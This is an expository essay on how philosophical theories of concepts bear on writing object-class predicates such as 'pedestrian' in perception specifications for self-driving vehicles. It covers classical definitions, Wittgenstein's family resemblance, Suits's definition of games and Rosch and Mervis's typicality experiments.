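# Family resemblance, prototypes and the definition of object classes in perception specifications

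## Definitions, concepts and object-class predicates

A perception specification is a written statement of what a machine must do in response to what its cameras and other sensors detect, such as braking for pedestrians or stopping at red lights. It has to refer to classes of objects, and engineers who want to prove that a design meets the specification write these classes as symbols in a logical language. How to define a class is an old philosophical problem. Philosophers since Socrates have tried to do it by finding conditions that all the members and nothing else meet. In the twentieth century, Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that an ordinary word such as "game" has no definition of this kind, and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people rate some members of a category as better examples of it than others. Later writers have drawn on both to argue that nobody can completely specify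 a class such as "pedestrian".

### Conditions and extensions

A category, or class, is a group of things that people treat as one kind. Someone who can think of those things as belonging together has a concept of that category. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The main candidates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) are mental representations, abilities, and abstract objects such as the meanings of words. A specification can be written without settling this dispute because it needs an extension, the set of all things to which a word or predicate applies. Two concepts can have the same extension. For example, "triangular figure" and "trilateral figure", from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, differ in meaning because one is about angles and the other is about sides, but they apply to the same shapes.

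A necessary condition is one that everything in the class meets. A sufficient condition is one that only things in the class meet, so that meeting it settles membership. Being an integer is necessary for being an odd number but not sufficient, since 4 is an integer too. Not being a multiple of two is also necessary, and it is not sufficient either, since 2.5 is no multiple of two. Put the two conditions together and only the odd numbers pass. A set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient is a classical definition, and for odd numbers it fits on one line:

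Odd(n) ⇔ Integer(n) ∧ ¬∃k (Integer(k) ∧ n = 2k)

A number is odd if and only if it is an integer and is not twice any integer. This definition also classifies numbers that nobody has ever written down, which no list could do.

A counterexample shows that a proposed definition is too broad or too narrow. In *The Classical View*, a chapter of their book on categories, Smith and Medin (1981) represent a square by four features: being a closed figure, having four sides, having equal sides, and having equal angles. Without the equal angles, the definition would be too broad because it would include rhombuses that are not squares. It would be too narrow if it also required the figure to be red, because it would then exclude blue squares.

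Merely possible counterexamples also count against a definition. Suppose that no bachelor happened to wear a wedding ring. Every bachelor would then be both ringless and unmarried, but, as Smith and Medin argue, only being unmarried is essential, because a bachelor could put on a ring and still be a bachelor. Specification writers have a practical reason to require that a definition hold for possible cases as well as actual ones, since their machine will have to classify objects that nobody had seen when they wrote the rule.

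"Chair" is harder to define than "square". In *Scepticism of the Instrument*, Wells (1905) listed armchairs, dentists' chairs, thrones, opera stalls and chairs that shade off into benches. He offered, with the help of an intelligent joiner, to defeat any definition of "chair" that his audience could give him. If we define a chair as "a piece of furniture with legs and a back, made for one person to sit on", we exclude beanbag chairs, which have neither legs nor a proper back. If we drop both requirements, we include stools. We can reply that a beanbag chair is not really a chair, but we are then deciding how people should use the word instead of reporting how they do.

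Wells may not have been able to defeat every proposed definition of "chair". Smith and Medin, writing about Wittgenstein's "game", treat the claim that a class has no defining features as equivalent to the claim that nobody has yet found any, because one good proposal would refute either. That goes a little too far, since a class might lack defining features for a reason that someone could discover, which would explain the failed definitions. But the evidence about "chair" is mostly a series of such failures, so it is safer to say that the word seems to have no classical definition. Wells himself thought its looseness mattered very little in practical affairs, where someone who orders two eggs for breakfast gets two eggs.

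### The classical theory of concepts

According to the classical theory of concepts, the concepts behind ordinary words, like the concept of an odd number, are built out of simpler concepts that amount to a classical definition. The standard example is "bachelor", which is built from "unmarried" and "man". Much of the theory's appeal is that one list of conditions serves three purposes, which Margolis and Laurence describe in their survey chapter *Concepts*.

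A concept's list of constituents fixes its extension, so something is a bachelor if and only if it is unmarried and a man. The list also guides recognition. To decide whether the thing in a tree is a bird, someone checks each constituent of the concept against it, and it is a bird if and only if they all apply. Learning reverses this process, as the learner uses experience to assemble constituents they already have into a new concept.

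The classical theory has few adherents left in psychology. In philosophy, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is much more common to hold that some complex concepts fit the classical pattern and others do not. One problem for the theory is that more than two thousand years of searching have produced few agreed definitions. Logic and mathematics supply some, and a few everyday words such as "sister" seem safe, but even "bachelor" is uncertain. The Pope is an unmarried man, yet Margolis and Laurence doubt that he is a bachelor. Defenders can answer that people know the definitions tacitly and cannot easily bring them to mind, which is possible but does not supply the missing definitions.

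A second problem for the theory comes from experiments. People sort robins into the category of birds faster than they sort ostriches, and the theory does not explain why checking one list of conditions should take longer for some birds than for others. But sorting speed is evidence about recognition. It bears on the category's extension only if the conditions people use to recognise birds are the same ones that make something a bird, and the philosopher Georges Rey pointed out in 1983 that they need not be. Smith and Medin similarly distinguish the core of a concept from its identification procedure.

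Good examples support Rey's view. If a surgeon alters a dog so that it looks like a raccoon, most people, including children, judge that it is still a dog. A lump of metal is gold because of its atomic number, but people had the concept of gold, and mostly identified it correctly by colour and weight, long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. Different things can therefore do the three jobs, so an argument that no list of conditions does one of them doesn't settle whether a list could do the other two.

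Smith and Medin also take their version of the theory to exclude "either/or" classes, such as the strike in baseball, which may be a called strike or a swinging strike, because the two kinds need not share any feature. A logician would not impose this restriction, since the "or" can be written inside a single condition, "called or swinging", which all strikes and only strikes meet. That condition is adequate as a definition if the purpose is to fix the extension of the class, but not if the purpose is to find the shared nature of strikes.

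### A braking requirement

Consider a toy requirement for a self-driving vehicle: for every x, if x is a pedestrian and x is in the vehicle's path, the vehicle brakes. In logical notation it becomes

∀x (Pedestrian(x) ∧ InPath(x) → Brakes)

where ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and Brakes is short for the whole sentence "the vehicle brakes". A real requirement would add times, speeds and distances. Pedestrian(x) is an object-class predicate, a symbol that is true of exactly the objects of one class.

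Suppose that engineers want to prove that a design meets the requirement. They might start from two premises:

1. ∀x (Pedestrian(x) ∧ InPath(x) → Detected(x))
2. ∀x (Detected(x) → Brakes)

Let a be any object, and assume that it is a pedestrian and in the path. By the first premise the system detects a, and by the second the vehicle brakes. Since a could be any object, the requirement follows. No step depends on what a pedestrian is, so the proof remains valid if we replace "Pedestrian" throughout with "Wodget", a nonsense word of Wells's.

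The mathematician David Hilbert wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege in 1899 that his axioms for geometry, and Pythagoras' theorem with them, would hold of any system of things that stood in the right relations, even "love, law, chimney-sweep". Frege objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* recounts, that giving the words new meanings changes the subject, and that truths about the new subject settle little about the old one. Like Hilbert, an engineer can check the steps of the braking proof without considering what its terms refer to. But Frege's point matters to someone crossing the road, who needs the proof to be about people on foot.

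Somebody has to interpret the formula before it can be true or false of a real street. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* describes an interpretation as supplying the missing information about what the words mean. It provides a domain of objects for "every x" to range over and something for each predicate symbol to stand for, which logicians commonly take to be a set. An Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logical consequence identifies a predicate's meaning with its extension, which may be empty.

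Whether a vehicle meets a requirement to brake for pedestrians in its path can depend on which objects count as pedestrians. In one example, the domain consists of a woman on the pavement, a child on a kick scooter in the vehicle's path, and a plastic bag, and the vehicle does not brake. If the extension of Pedestrian contains only the woman, the requirement is true, because she is not in the path. If it also contains the child, the requirement is false, although the formula, the street and the vehicle's behaviour are the same. If the extension is empty, the requirement is true even of a vehicle that never brakes.

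### Symbol, truth condition and decision procedure

People who write requirements for software ran into this gap well before anybody tried to specify machine perception. The software engineer Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, proposed closing it with what he called designations. A designation pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognising what the term stands for:

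Mother(x, y) ≈ x is the genetic mother of y

Jackson specifies "genetic" because "mother" alone would leave readers unsure about stepmothers and adoptive mothers, and "natural mother" would leave them unsure about surrogate mothers. The rule has to be good enough for the world as it will be while the system is in use, but he did not expect it to remove every hard case. "b is a bird" may therefore do for a children's zoo but would be useless in a system for studying evolution. He would not designate some everyday words at all, such as "flight", because nobody can say in general whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same one. He also concluded that a proof that a system meets its requirements can be no more accurate than the match between the formal terms and the world.

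Jackson's worst case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel was supposed to indicate that a valve was shut if and only if it was. Instead, the light showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, so the panel indicated a shut valve when the valve was open. Jackson thought the lack of an explicit designation for "valve shut" had made the mistake easy.

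A specification writer who uses the predicate Pedestrian(x) may want any of three things. The first is a symbol that can be used in a proof according to the rules of logic. The second is a truth condition, which states what has to be the case in the world for the predicate to be true of an object, and so gives the predicate an extension. The third is a decision procedure, which takes sensor data and returns yes or no. The valve at Three Mile Island illustrates the difference. The symbol was in order and the truth condition was the position of the valve, but the decision procedure relied on a reading of the current, which gave the wrong answer.

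For odd numbers, the truth condition is the definition above and the procedure is to check the last digit. The two always agree, so the difference between them is easy to miss. Whether a computer program will ever stop running also has an exact truth condition, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer the question for every program. In machine perception, it is common to have a procedure without a truth condition. A trained image classifier returns an answer for every picture it receives, but without a separate truth condition nobody can tell which answers are wrong.

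The truth condition for Pedestrian(x) should be separate from the procedure the detector uses to report pedestrians. The first premise of the braking proof links Pedestrian(x), which describes something in the street, to Detected(x), which describes something in the machine. This premise is worth testing because it can be false. If a pedestrian were defined as whatever the detector reports as one, the premise would mean only that the system detects whatever it detects in the path. Nothing could refute that, and a proof based on it would not guarantee the safety of people on foot.

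The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness explains that philosophers distinguish relative borderline cases, in which the question has a definite answer but our means of finding it fall short, from absolute ones, in which the question itself is incomplete. A shape in fog that may be a man or a post is a relative case, because a better sensor would settle it. A child on a kick scooter looks more like an absolute case. Engineers can see her perfectly, know her age, her speed and the make of the scooter, and still not know whether the word "pedestrian" covers her.

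If "pedestrian", like "chair", has no classical definition, a specification writer can still use the symbol in a proof, since the proof above did not rely on a definition. The writer may also still have a decision procedure, because people recognise pedestrians without consulting a definition and it is not obvious that a machine would need one. The truth condition is harder to keep. In the classical theory, a list of conditions fixes the extension of "pedestrian", and it remains to be seen what else could fix it.

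## Wittgenstein's family resemblance

If no list of conditions fixes the extension of a word like "chair", similarities among chairs might fix it instead. This idea is usually traced to Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (*Philosophische Untersuchungen*), published in 1953, two years after his death. He discusses games in §65 to §71, with further remarks up to §80. His claim in these sections is slightly different from the idea usually traced to them.

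### Looking at games

Wittgenstein has been describing what he calls language-games, simple activities in which people use words, such as giving and obeying orders. His discussion of family resemblance starts in §65, where an imagined critic complains that he has never explained what makes all of these activities language. Wittgenstein agrees that he hasn't. He replies that they have no single thing in common that leads us to use one word for them all, but are related to each other in many different ways.

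In §66 Wittgenstein asks the reader to look and see whether ordinary games have something in common, rather than assume they must because they share a name. Card games have a good deal in common with board games, but they lack some features and add others. Patience, a card game for one player, involves no competition. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it is not winning or losing. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of very different kinds. Singing and dancing games are entertaining but have few of the other features.

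Wittgenstein finds a network of overlapping similarities. In §67 he calls them family resemblances, because build, eye colour, gait and temperament recur among relatives in the same way. He says the kinds of number also form a family. We call a new kind of thing a number because it has a direct affinity with several things already called numbers, and through them an indirect affinity with the rest. He compares extending the concept of number to spinning a thread, whose strength comes from the overlap of many fibres, none of which has to run the whole length.

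Four items with two features each are enough to show the structure:

AB, BC, CD, DE

Chess uses a board and has an opponent, tennis has an opponent and uses a ball, a child throwing a ball against a wall uses a ball and plays alone, and patience is played alone with cards. Each game shares a feature with the next, but none of these features occurs in all four, and chess and patience share none of them. The example shows that overlapping features can link the members of a class without any feature common to all. It doesn't show that games are such a class, because the list may omit a feature that all games share.

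From §68 onwards Wittgenstein discusses whether concepts need fixed boundaries. An imagined critic suggests that a game is anything that falls under one of the narrower concepts, such as board game or card game. Wittgenstein answers that this need not be so, because we can use a word with or without a fixed boundary, and he thinks we use "game" without one. Rules do not cover every use of the word, just as no rule of tennis limits how high a player may throw the ball, yet tennis still has rules.

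Wittgenstein says in §69 that we would explain what a game is by describing some games and adding that these and similar things are games. We have no more exact knowledge to give, because nobody has drawn a boundary around the concept. Anyone may draw one for a special purpose, but people could already use the word without it, just as they could measure in paces before someone defined a pace as 75 centimetres.

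Someone who reports that plants covered the ground likewise knows what they are talking about without a definition of "plant" (§70). In a note beside this section, a person asks someone to show the children a game, then protests when the other person teaches them to gamble with dice. The protest is fair even if the speaker never thought of dice when making the request. People who write requirements are often in this position when a system does something they had not thought to forbid.

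Frege compared a concept to a region and held that an area without clear boundaries is not a region. In §71 Wittgenstein answers with the order "Stay roughly here", which someone might give in a city square while pointing. The order makes sense although the speaker has drawn no boundary. Examples of games work in the same way. A teacher who gives them expects the learner to use them in a particular way, not to extract a common feature that the teacher could not put into words.

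### Features, rules and usefulness

These sections contain three claims:

- Games have no common feature in virtue of which we call them games.
- No rule settles, for every case, whether the word "game" applies.
- The word is no less useful for that.

The wording of the claim about features matters, because all games do share some features, such as being activities and taking time. The games researcher Jesper Juul notes in *Ring a Ring o' Roses as a Game* that it is easy to think of things that all of Wittgenstein's examples share. But walking to work is also an activity that takes time, so shared features like these do not provide a classical definition.

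Wittgenstein supports the claim about rules with an example in §80. Someone sees a chair and goes to fetch it, but it vanishes. A few seconds later it is back and he can touch it, and then it seems to vanish again. We have no rule for whether to call this a chair, and we have never felt the need for one. The claim about rules could be true even if the claim about features were false, since chairs might all share a feature even if we had no rules for deciding whether a thing that comes and goes has it.

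A name without a fixed meaning can still be useful. Wittgenstein compares it to a table that stands on four legs instead of three and so sometimes wobbles, but is still usable (§79). According to *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position* (2019), he objected to the assumption that every definition must state an essence, not to definitions as such.

Wittgenstein's examples of useful inexact words mostly involve people who can ask each other what they meant. A man told roughly where to stand in a square can ask "Here?", and probably nothing happens if he goes two metres too far. A vehicle has to brake or not brake without such clarification, and a proof about its behaviour treats Pedestrian(x) as either true or false of each object. Wittgenstein allowed for this when he wrote that a special purpose may require a boundary. His claim that inexact words are useful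 therefore doesn't show that specifications can leave their classes as loose as ordinary speech does.

### Joining the features with "or"

Most of the criticism has concerned the claim about features. In the pattern AB, BC, CD, DE, every item has A or B or C or D or E. In §67 Wittgenstein imagines a critic who says that this disjunction is itself common to all the items. He replies that the critic is only playing with a word, and that one might as well claim that something runs through the whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of its fibres.

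Wittgenstein is right that the overlapping of a thread's fibres is not another fibre. "Each has one of the five features" would be a poor explanation of why we call all these things games. But a specification writer may need only to settle which objects belong to the class, and a definition that joins the features with "or" can do that, as it does for strikes in baseball.

The critic's disjunction fails at this too, because it is far too broad. Someone who eats lunch alone has feature D. A better attempt joins the pairs:

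(A ∧ B) ∨ (B ∧ C) ∨ (C ∧ D) ∨ (D ∧ E)

This excludes the lunch and includes all four games. But it also includes a factory inspector who bounces tennis balls alone to test them, and it excludes hopscotch. We could add more features and pairs, but Wittgenstein raises a deeper difficulty in §68. A disjunction covers only the kinds of game that its author listed, and somebody may invent something tomorrow that everyone calls a game but that has none of the listed pairs. A disjunction is a good definition when the list of kinds is closed, but the list for "game" does not seem to be.

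In *Universals and Family Resemblances*, Renford Bambrough (1961) argued that Wittgenstein had solved the problem of universals, the question of what, if anything, things with the same name have in common. Realists answer that they share a real feature, and nominalists that they share only the name. Bambrough imagined ten members of the Churchill family and ten features that make up the Churchill face, such as a high forehead and a cleft chin. Each person has all but one of the features, and the missing feature is different for each. Any two people therefore share eight features and look clearly alike, but no feature appears in all ten faces.

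On Bambrough's reading of Wittgenstein, the nominalist is wrong to hold that games have only their name in common, and the realist is wrong to demand some further feature that makes them games. Bambrough concluded that games "have nothing in common except that they are games". On this view, the word "game" has an extension but no definition. That chess is a game is a fact about chess as well as about how people talk, even if nobody can state the fact in other words. Bambrough may be right, but his answer gives a specification writer little to work with. The statement "x is a pedestrian if and only if x is a pedestrian" is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a child on a kick scooter is a pedestrian.

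### Common features that nobody can see

Bambrough's Churchills have their ancestry in common as well as the face. The philosopher Mandelbaum (1965), in *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts*, based an objection on this. If three strangers in a set of photographs all had round heads, deep-set eyes and dark curly hair, we would speak of a family resemblance only as a metaphor, because they are not relatives. People are a family because of a relation between them, which we cannot find by inspecting their faces.

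Mandelbaum thought that games might share something of this kind, a capacity to be of "absorbing non-practical interest" to players or spectators. A woman turning over cards and moving them between piles may say that she is telling fortunes, and an observer cannot then insist that she is playing a game, however closely her movements resemble solitaire. Two boys in an angry fight may likewise do much the same things as two wrestlers in a gymnasium. Mandelbaum suggested that the difference might lie in purpose. Rule books leave this out because their writers assume that readers already know what a game is.

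Mandelbaum argued that Wittgenstein had looked for a common feature of games in the wrong place, among the things that a description of how to play would mention. He did not claim that such a feature must exist. The criticism is not entirely fair, because Wittgenstein also asked whether all games are entertaining, which is a question about their effect on people. Mandelbaum's own suggestion, that games can be of absorbing non-practical interest, fails as a definition because the same is true of novels and stamp collecting. But his examples show that a short survey of boards, balls and opponents cannot establish that games have no common feature. Relational definitions later became popular in the philosophy of art, the field Mandelbaum was writing about. Kaufman (2007), in *Family Resemblances, Relationalism, and the Meaning of 'Art'*, described the subject as awash with them, though he wrote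 to oppose the trend.

A relational feature would also be hard for a perception system to detect from images. A camera above the table could record every movement of the cards and still not distinguish solitaire from fortune-telling. The woman's purpose could determine whether "x is playing a game" is true, even if the images gave no reliable way to tell.

### Suits's definition of game-playing

Bernard Suits went further than Mandelbaum and offered a definition. To play a game, according to Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, a person must meet four conditions:

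1. They try to bring about a specific state of affairs.
2. They use only means that certain rules permit.
3. The rules permit fewer means than would be available without them.
4. The person accepts this limitation solely because it makes the activity possible.

Suits began with a simpler idea, that players deliberately choose inefficient means, as runners do when they go round a track instead of cutting across the infield. Golf seemed to be a counterexample. Its aim is to get the ball into the hole in the fewest strokes, and using a club is not an inefficient way to do that, because a stroke is a swing of a club. Suits therefore separated winning from a more basic goal that the rules make harder to reach. In golf this goal is to have the ball in the hole, which a player could achieve by hand. In chess it is an arrangement of the pieces that immobilises the opponent's king, which a player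 could reach by moving a knight illegally. The condition about reasons excludes people such as politicians who refuse to lie to win an election, because they limit their means for a reason outside the activity.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits called the basic goal of a game "prelusory". The Marginalian (2026) includes his explanation that we can describe such a goal independently of any game. The book also gives a short version of his definition of game-playing, "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In the preface, Suits accused Wittgenstein of deciding beforehand that games could not be defined.

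The definition fits most of Wittgenstein's examples, including chess, tennis and patience. Patience fits because anyone who merely wanted the cards in order could sort the pack directly. Our pattern of boards, balls and cards had left out this restriction on means. Singing and dancing games are harder to fit. The German word in §66 is *Reigenspiele*, and the example that critics discuss, ring-a-ring o' roses, comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's English translation. Children hold hands, walk in a circle singing, and fall down at the end of the song. They do not seem to be pursuing a goal by restricted means. If we said that the goal was for everyone to be on the ground and that the song was a slow way of getting there, ballet would also count as a game, because the dancers could walk straight to their final positions.

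Suits did not take this option. His Grasshopper, the book's main character, says that ring-a-ring o' roses is a choreographed song and no more a game than *Swan Lake*. In *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, the philosopher Hurka (2019) accepts that the definition does not match the English word here. The definition also includes mountain climbing, which we don't usually call a game. Hurka defends it by arguing that activities which share important features belong together, whatever we usually call them.

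The child with the ball is a closer case. The child could achieve the goal of having the ball in hand by never letting go, so the definition fits if the child follows a rule that the ball must hit the wall first. But it is doubtful that there is such a rule. *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample* argues that the supposed rules of catch, a similar game, are only descriptions made up afterwards. Nobody appeals to them during play, and nobody can cheat at catch. If the child is throwing the ball with no goal or rule, Suits would have to deny that this is a game. Some English speakers would agree that the child is playing but not playing a game. German uses the single word *Spiel* for both play and games, so the example is stronger in Wittgenstein's original German.

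Suits's own examples also go beyond what people ordinarily call games. In one, someone wants to stop a murder, has a loaded gun and no objection to killing, but decides for no further reason to use only non-lethal means. By Suits's definition, the attempted rescue is a game.

The philosopher Colin McGinn has replied that Suits was after the essence of games, not the common usage of the word. His critics answer that this assumes games have an essence, which is what Wittgenstein questioned. The dispute fits a remark in §76 of *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein says that he could not accept someone else's sharp boundary as the one he had always wanted to draw, but that his concept and the other person's are akin. Suits found a feature that a great many games share and that Wittgenstein's survey missed, but he did not find a classical definition of "game" as people use the word.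 His success should still make us cautious about saying that no such definition exists.

### Resemblance without limit

Mandelbaum cites Robert Richman, who pointed out in 1962 that family resemblances may explain why we extend a word to new things but seem to set no limit to the process. Nothing in the pattern AB, BC, CD, DE prevents us from continuing with EF and FG. For example, a chess match resembles a court case, in which two sides take turns under strict rules, a court case resembles a business meeting, and a business meeting resembles a family dinner. If resemblance is enough, all four are games. In *Family Resemblance*, McGinn makes the related point that people can look alike whether or not they belong to the same family, as Finns do.

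One reply, from the forum post *Games and Family Resemblances*, is that the members of such a class form a cluster, in which each member is more like some other member than any member is like a non-member. We can test this on the pattern by counting shared features. Each of the four items shares one feature with its nearest fellow member. If the nearest outsider is FG, which shares no feature with any of them, the condition holds and the class has a limit. If EF is also an outsider, the condition fails, because DE shares one feature with EF, as it does with CD.

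So the reply works where there is a gap between the class and everything else. The post's example is a syndrome, whose cases may resemble each other much more than they resemble other illnesses. There is no such gap between solitaire and fortune-telling, at least if we count only what people do with the cards. Someone has to decide which features count and how much. Rosch and her colleague Carolyn Mervis later devised a measure that scores an item by how many members of its category share its features. It does not remove this difficulty, because it needs a list of members to start from.

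Wittgenstein did not hold that a thing is a game if and only if it resembles other games, which is the view the objection defeats. He wrote that the teacher intends the examples to be taken in a particular way, and in §75 that we express our knowledge of games partly by saying that we would hardly call this or that a game. On his account, people's practice of applying the word, and of refusing to apply it, limits what counts as a game. The similarities therefore do not fix the word's extension by themselves. A specification writer who describes a few pedestrians and adds "and similar things" has not given a truth condition unless the reader already shares the practice.

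### Family resemblance and vagueness

A class without a common feature can still have sharp boundaries, though Wittgenstein's quick move from the features of games to the boundaries of the word may suggest otherwise. For example, suppose a class contains everything that has at least two of the features A, B and C. Some members may have only A and B, others only B and C, and others only A and C, so no feature is common to all of them. But the class has a sharp boundary if it is always clear whether a thing has each feature. Wittgenstein's example of numbers supports this point, since he allows in §68 that someone could give "number" rigid boundaries by listing the kinds that count.

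A class can also have a common feature and blurred edges. Bald men all have little or no hair on their heads, but no exact number of hairs separates them from other men. Odd numbers have a common feature and a sharp edge, while games, if Wittgenstein is right, have neither.

These problems call for different remedies. If a class lacks a common feature, the writer of a specification can try joining features with "or", or requiring a count such as "at least two of the three". The resulting definition may be long but exact. If the edge of the class is blurred, the writer has to choose where to draw the line, as legislators and people who write labelling rules do, because looking harder for features will not help.

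In §77, Wittgenstein considers how much freedom we have in drawing a sharp boundary for a blurred concept. Someone who has to draw a sharp picture corresponding to a blurred red rectangle could draw several slightly different rectangles, and each would do. If the colours in the blurred picture run together without a trace of an edge, a circle or a heart would do just as well. He thought that people who look for definitions in ethics and aesthetics are in this second position. "Pedestrian" seems more like the blurred rectangle. People may disagree about a child on a kick scooter, but they agree that a woman walking across the road is a pedestrian and a plastic bag is not, so any reasonable boundary has to include the woman and exclude the bag.

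## Rosch's experiments on typicality

Wittgenstein told his readers to look at games and see what they have in common, but he reported only his own observations. In the 1970s, Rosch and Mervis, at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a similar task to several hundred students. Rosch and Mervis also wanted to explain typicality, which is how good an example of a category people judge an item to be. For instance, people largely agree that a car is a better example of a vehicle than a sled is. In *Family Resemblances* (1975), they suggested that an item seems typical to the extent that it shares attributes with other members of its category and not with members of other categories.

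### Counting shared attributes

Their first experiment used six broad categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. For each one they picked 20 items, from very typical to very untypical, using ratings Rosch had collected earlier on a seven-point scale. The vehicles ranged from car, truck and bus to skates, wheelbarrow and elevator. Each of 400 students received six items, one from each category, and had a minute and a half per item to write down its attributes. Twenty students described each item. The instructions gave example attributes for a bicycle, such as two wheels, pedals and not using fuel.

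Two judges then corrected the lists. They deleted attributes that were obviously false. If an attribute listed for one item was obviously true of another in the same category, they added it to the other item's list. They could not add attributes of their own, and they made few changes.

The family-resemblance score is a sum of weights. An attribute's weight is the number of items in the category that have it, from 1 to 20, and an item's score is the total weight of its attributes:

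score(x) = Σ n(a), summed over every attribute a of x

Here n(a) is the weight of attribute a. In the pattern AB, BC, CD, DE, the attributes B, C and D each occur in two items and so have a weight of 2, while A and E have a weight of 1. AB and DE therefore score 3, and BC and CD score 4. If the letters stand for the features of games we gave them earlier, tennis and a child throwing a ball at a wall score as better examples of games than chess does. That is surely wrong, and the error comes from the features, which we picked to illustrate a pattern. The quality of the score depends on the list of attributes, so it matters that Rosch and Mervis got theirs from students instead of writing it themselves.

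They ranked the items in each category by score and by typicality, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if the two orders were identical. They also counted the attributes shared by all five of the most typical items, and those shared by all five of the least typical.

| Category | Correlation between score and typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical items |
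|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

These correlations are very high and do not depend much on the exact formula. Rosch and Mervis repeated the calculation with the logarithm of each weight, so that going from one item to two counted for more than going from 18 to 19. The correlations were then between 0.84 and 0.93.

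Four of the six categories had only one attribute that belonged to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Three of these four attributes were also true of many things outside the category, so they could not be sufficient conditions for membership. For example, "you eat it" is true of many things besides fruit.

The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical (horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator) shared only two. Rosch and Mervis used this contrast to explain why people who heard their results often insisted that the members of a category must have many attributes in common, even when they could not think of one without a counterexample. People can easily make this mistake if the word "vehicle" makes them think of the best examples, because those do have a lot in common. Someone who pictures cars and buses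 while writing a rule for vehicles could easily include a condition that a horse doesn't meet.

The experiment is weaker evidence that these categories have no definition. Rosch and Mervis allowed that an ingenious philosopher or psychologist can always invent defining attributes for a category, and they were counting the attributes that students wrote down in 90 seconds. "It carries people or goods" seems true of all 20 vehicles, including the elevator. It is also true of a suitcase, but a more careful definition might exclude such things.

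Some of the items were also doubtful members of their categories. The furniture included a telephone and a vase, the weapons included words and a screwdriver, and tomato was on the lists for both fruit and vegetables. If a telephone is not furniture, it doesn't matter that it has little in common with a chair. Doubtful items may also have raised the correlations, since things that are barely in a category, or not in it at all, would probably score low on both measures.

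In a second experiment, another 400 students named three categories for each item. The more typical an item was, the more its original category dominated the answers, with correlations from 0.67 to 0.83 in five of the categories (Rosch and Mervis left out clothing by mistake). So poor examples of one category tend to belong to another that competes with it. A screwdriver, for instance, is more obviously a tool than a weapon.

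### Pictures of cars and chairs

In the third experiment, Rosch and Mervis used narrower categories: cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, with 15 pictures of each. A group of 32 students rated how well each picture fitted their idea of the category, and 150 others listed attributes, with ten students describing each picture. Typicality again correlated with the family-resemblance score, at 0.94 for cars, 0.84 for trucks, 0.88 for airplanes and tables, 0.81 for chairs, and 0.69 for lamps.

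But all the members shared many more attributes than in the first experiment. The claim that object classes have no common features therefore fits "vehicle" fairly well, but not "car". A specification writer can start from a good number of attributes that ordinary cars share, but has almost none to start from when describing vehicles.

The shared attributes still don't give a classical definition of "car". Trucks have many of them too, so even together they may not be sufficient. They aren't all necessary either, since a car with its wheels removed is still a car. Rosch and Mervis point out that a category like "vehicle" has a limited number of members with names of their own. The writer who needs "vehicle" could therefore list narrower classes instead, but would have to decide whether to include elevators.

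Two judges had chosen the pictures. For each category they picked the most typical picture, the worst one that people would still clearly call a car, a chair and so on, and a range in between. They deliberately left out the hard cases, so we can learn from the results how cars differ from one another but not where the category ends. The selection may also explain part of the contrast with the first experiment, whose items included telephones and skates.

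Rosch and Mervis compared two categories, cars and chairs, with their neighbours. They asked students what else an object might be if "car" or "chair" was nearly right but wrong. The most common answers were truck, bus and motorcycle for the car, and sofa, stool and cushion for the chair. The more typical a car or chair was, the fewer of its attributes also appeared in descriptions of those neighbours (the correlations were −0.86 for cars and −0.67 for chairs). The neighbours were good examples of their own kinds, so this comparison did not test the category boundary.

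### Learning categories of letters

Correlations cannot show that shared attributes make an item typical. To test this, Rosch and Mervis invented categories in which they controlled the attributes. One category had these six members:

JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF, QBLFS

No letter occurs in all six strings, but each string shares four letters with the next. The same scoring rule, applied to the letters, gives the strings scores of 15, 19, 21, 21, 19 and 15. Students learned to distinguish categories like this from others that shared no letters with them. They made an average of 2.8 errors on the two middle strings and 5.5 on the two at the ends. After practice they recognised the middle strings in 560 milliseconds, against 692 for the end ones, and they judged the middle strings to be more typical. When all six strings in a category had the same score, Rosch and Mervis found no significant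 differences.

Rosch and Mervis then taught those evenly matched letter strings alongside a rival category that used some of the same letters. The strings that shared the most letters with the rival category became the hardest to learn and the least typical. So overlap within a category and overlap with its rivals can each affect typicality. Letter strings are not much like cars, though, and other things may also influence how typical a car seems. Rosch and Mervis mention the frequency of items and the prominence of particular attributes as likely additional causes.

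### Cue validity and the basic level

Psychologists use the term cue validity for how well an attribute predicts a category:

validity of cue x for category y = (frequency of x in y) ÷ (total frequency of x in all the relevant categories)

Suppose a car park contains 30 cars and 10 motorcycles. All of them have headlights, so the validity of a headlight as a cue for "car" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. If all the cars and none of the motorcycles have steering wheels, a steering wheel has a validity of 1. Typical members of a category are those with many high-validity attributes.

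In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Rosch, Mervis and colleagues used this idea to compare levels in a hierarchy, such as vehicle, car and sports car. They argued that one level is basic, namely the most general level at which the members of a category share many attributes. It is usually in the middle, as "car" and "chair" are. They measured how distinct a category is by adding up the validities of its attributes.

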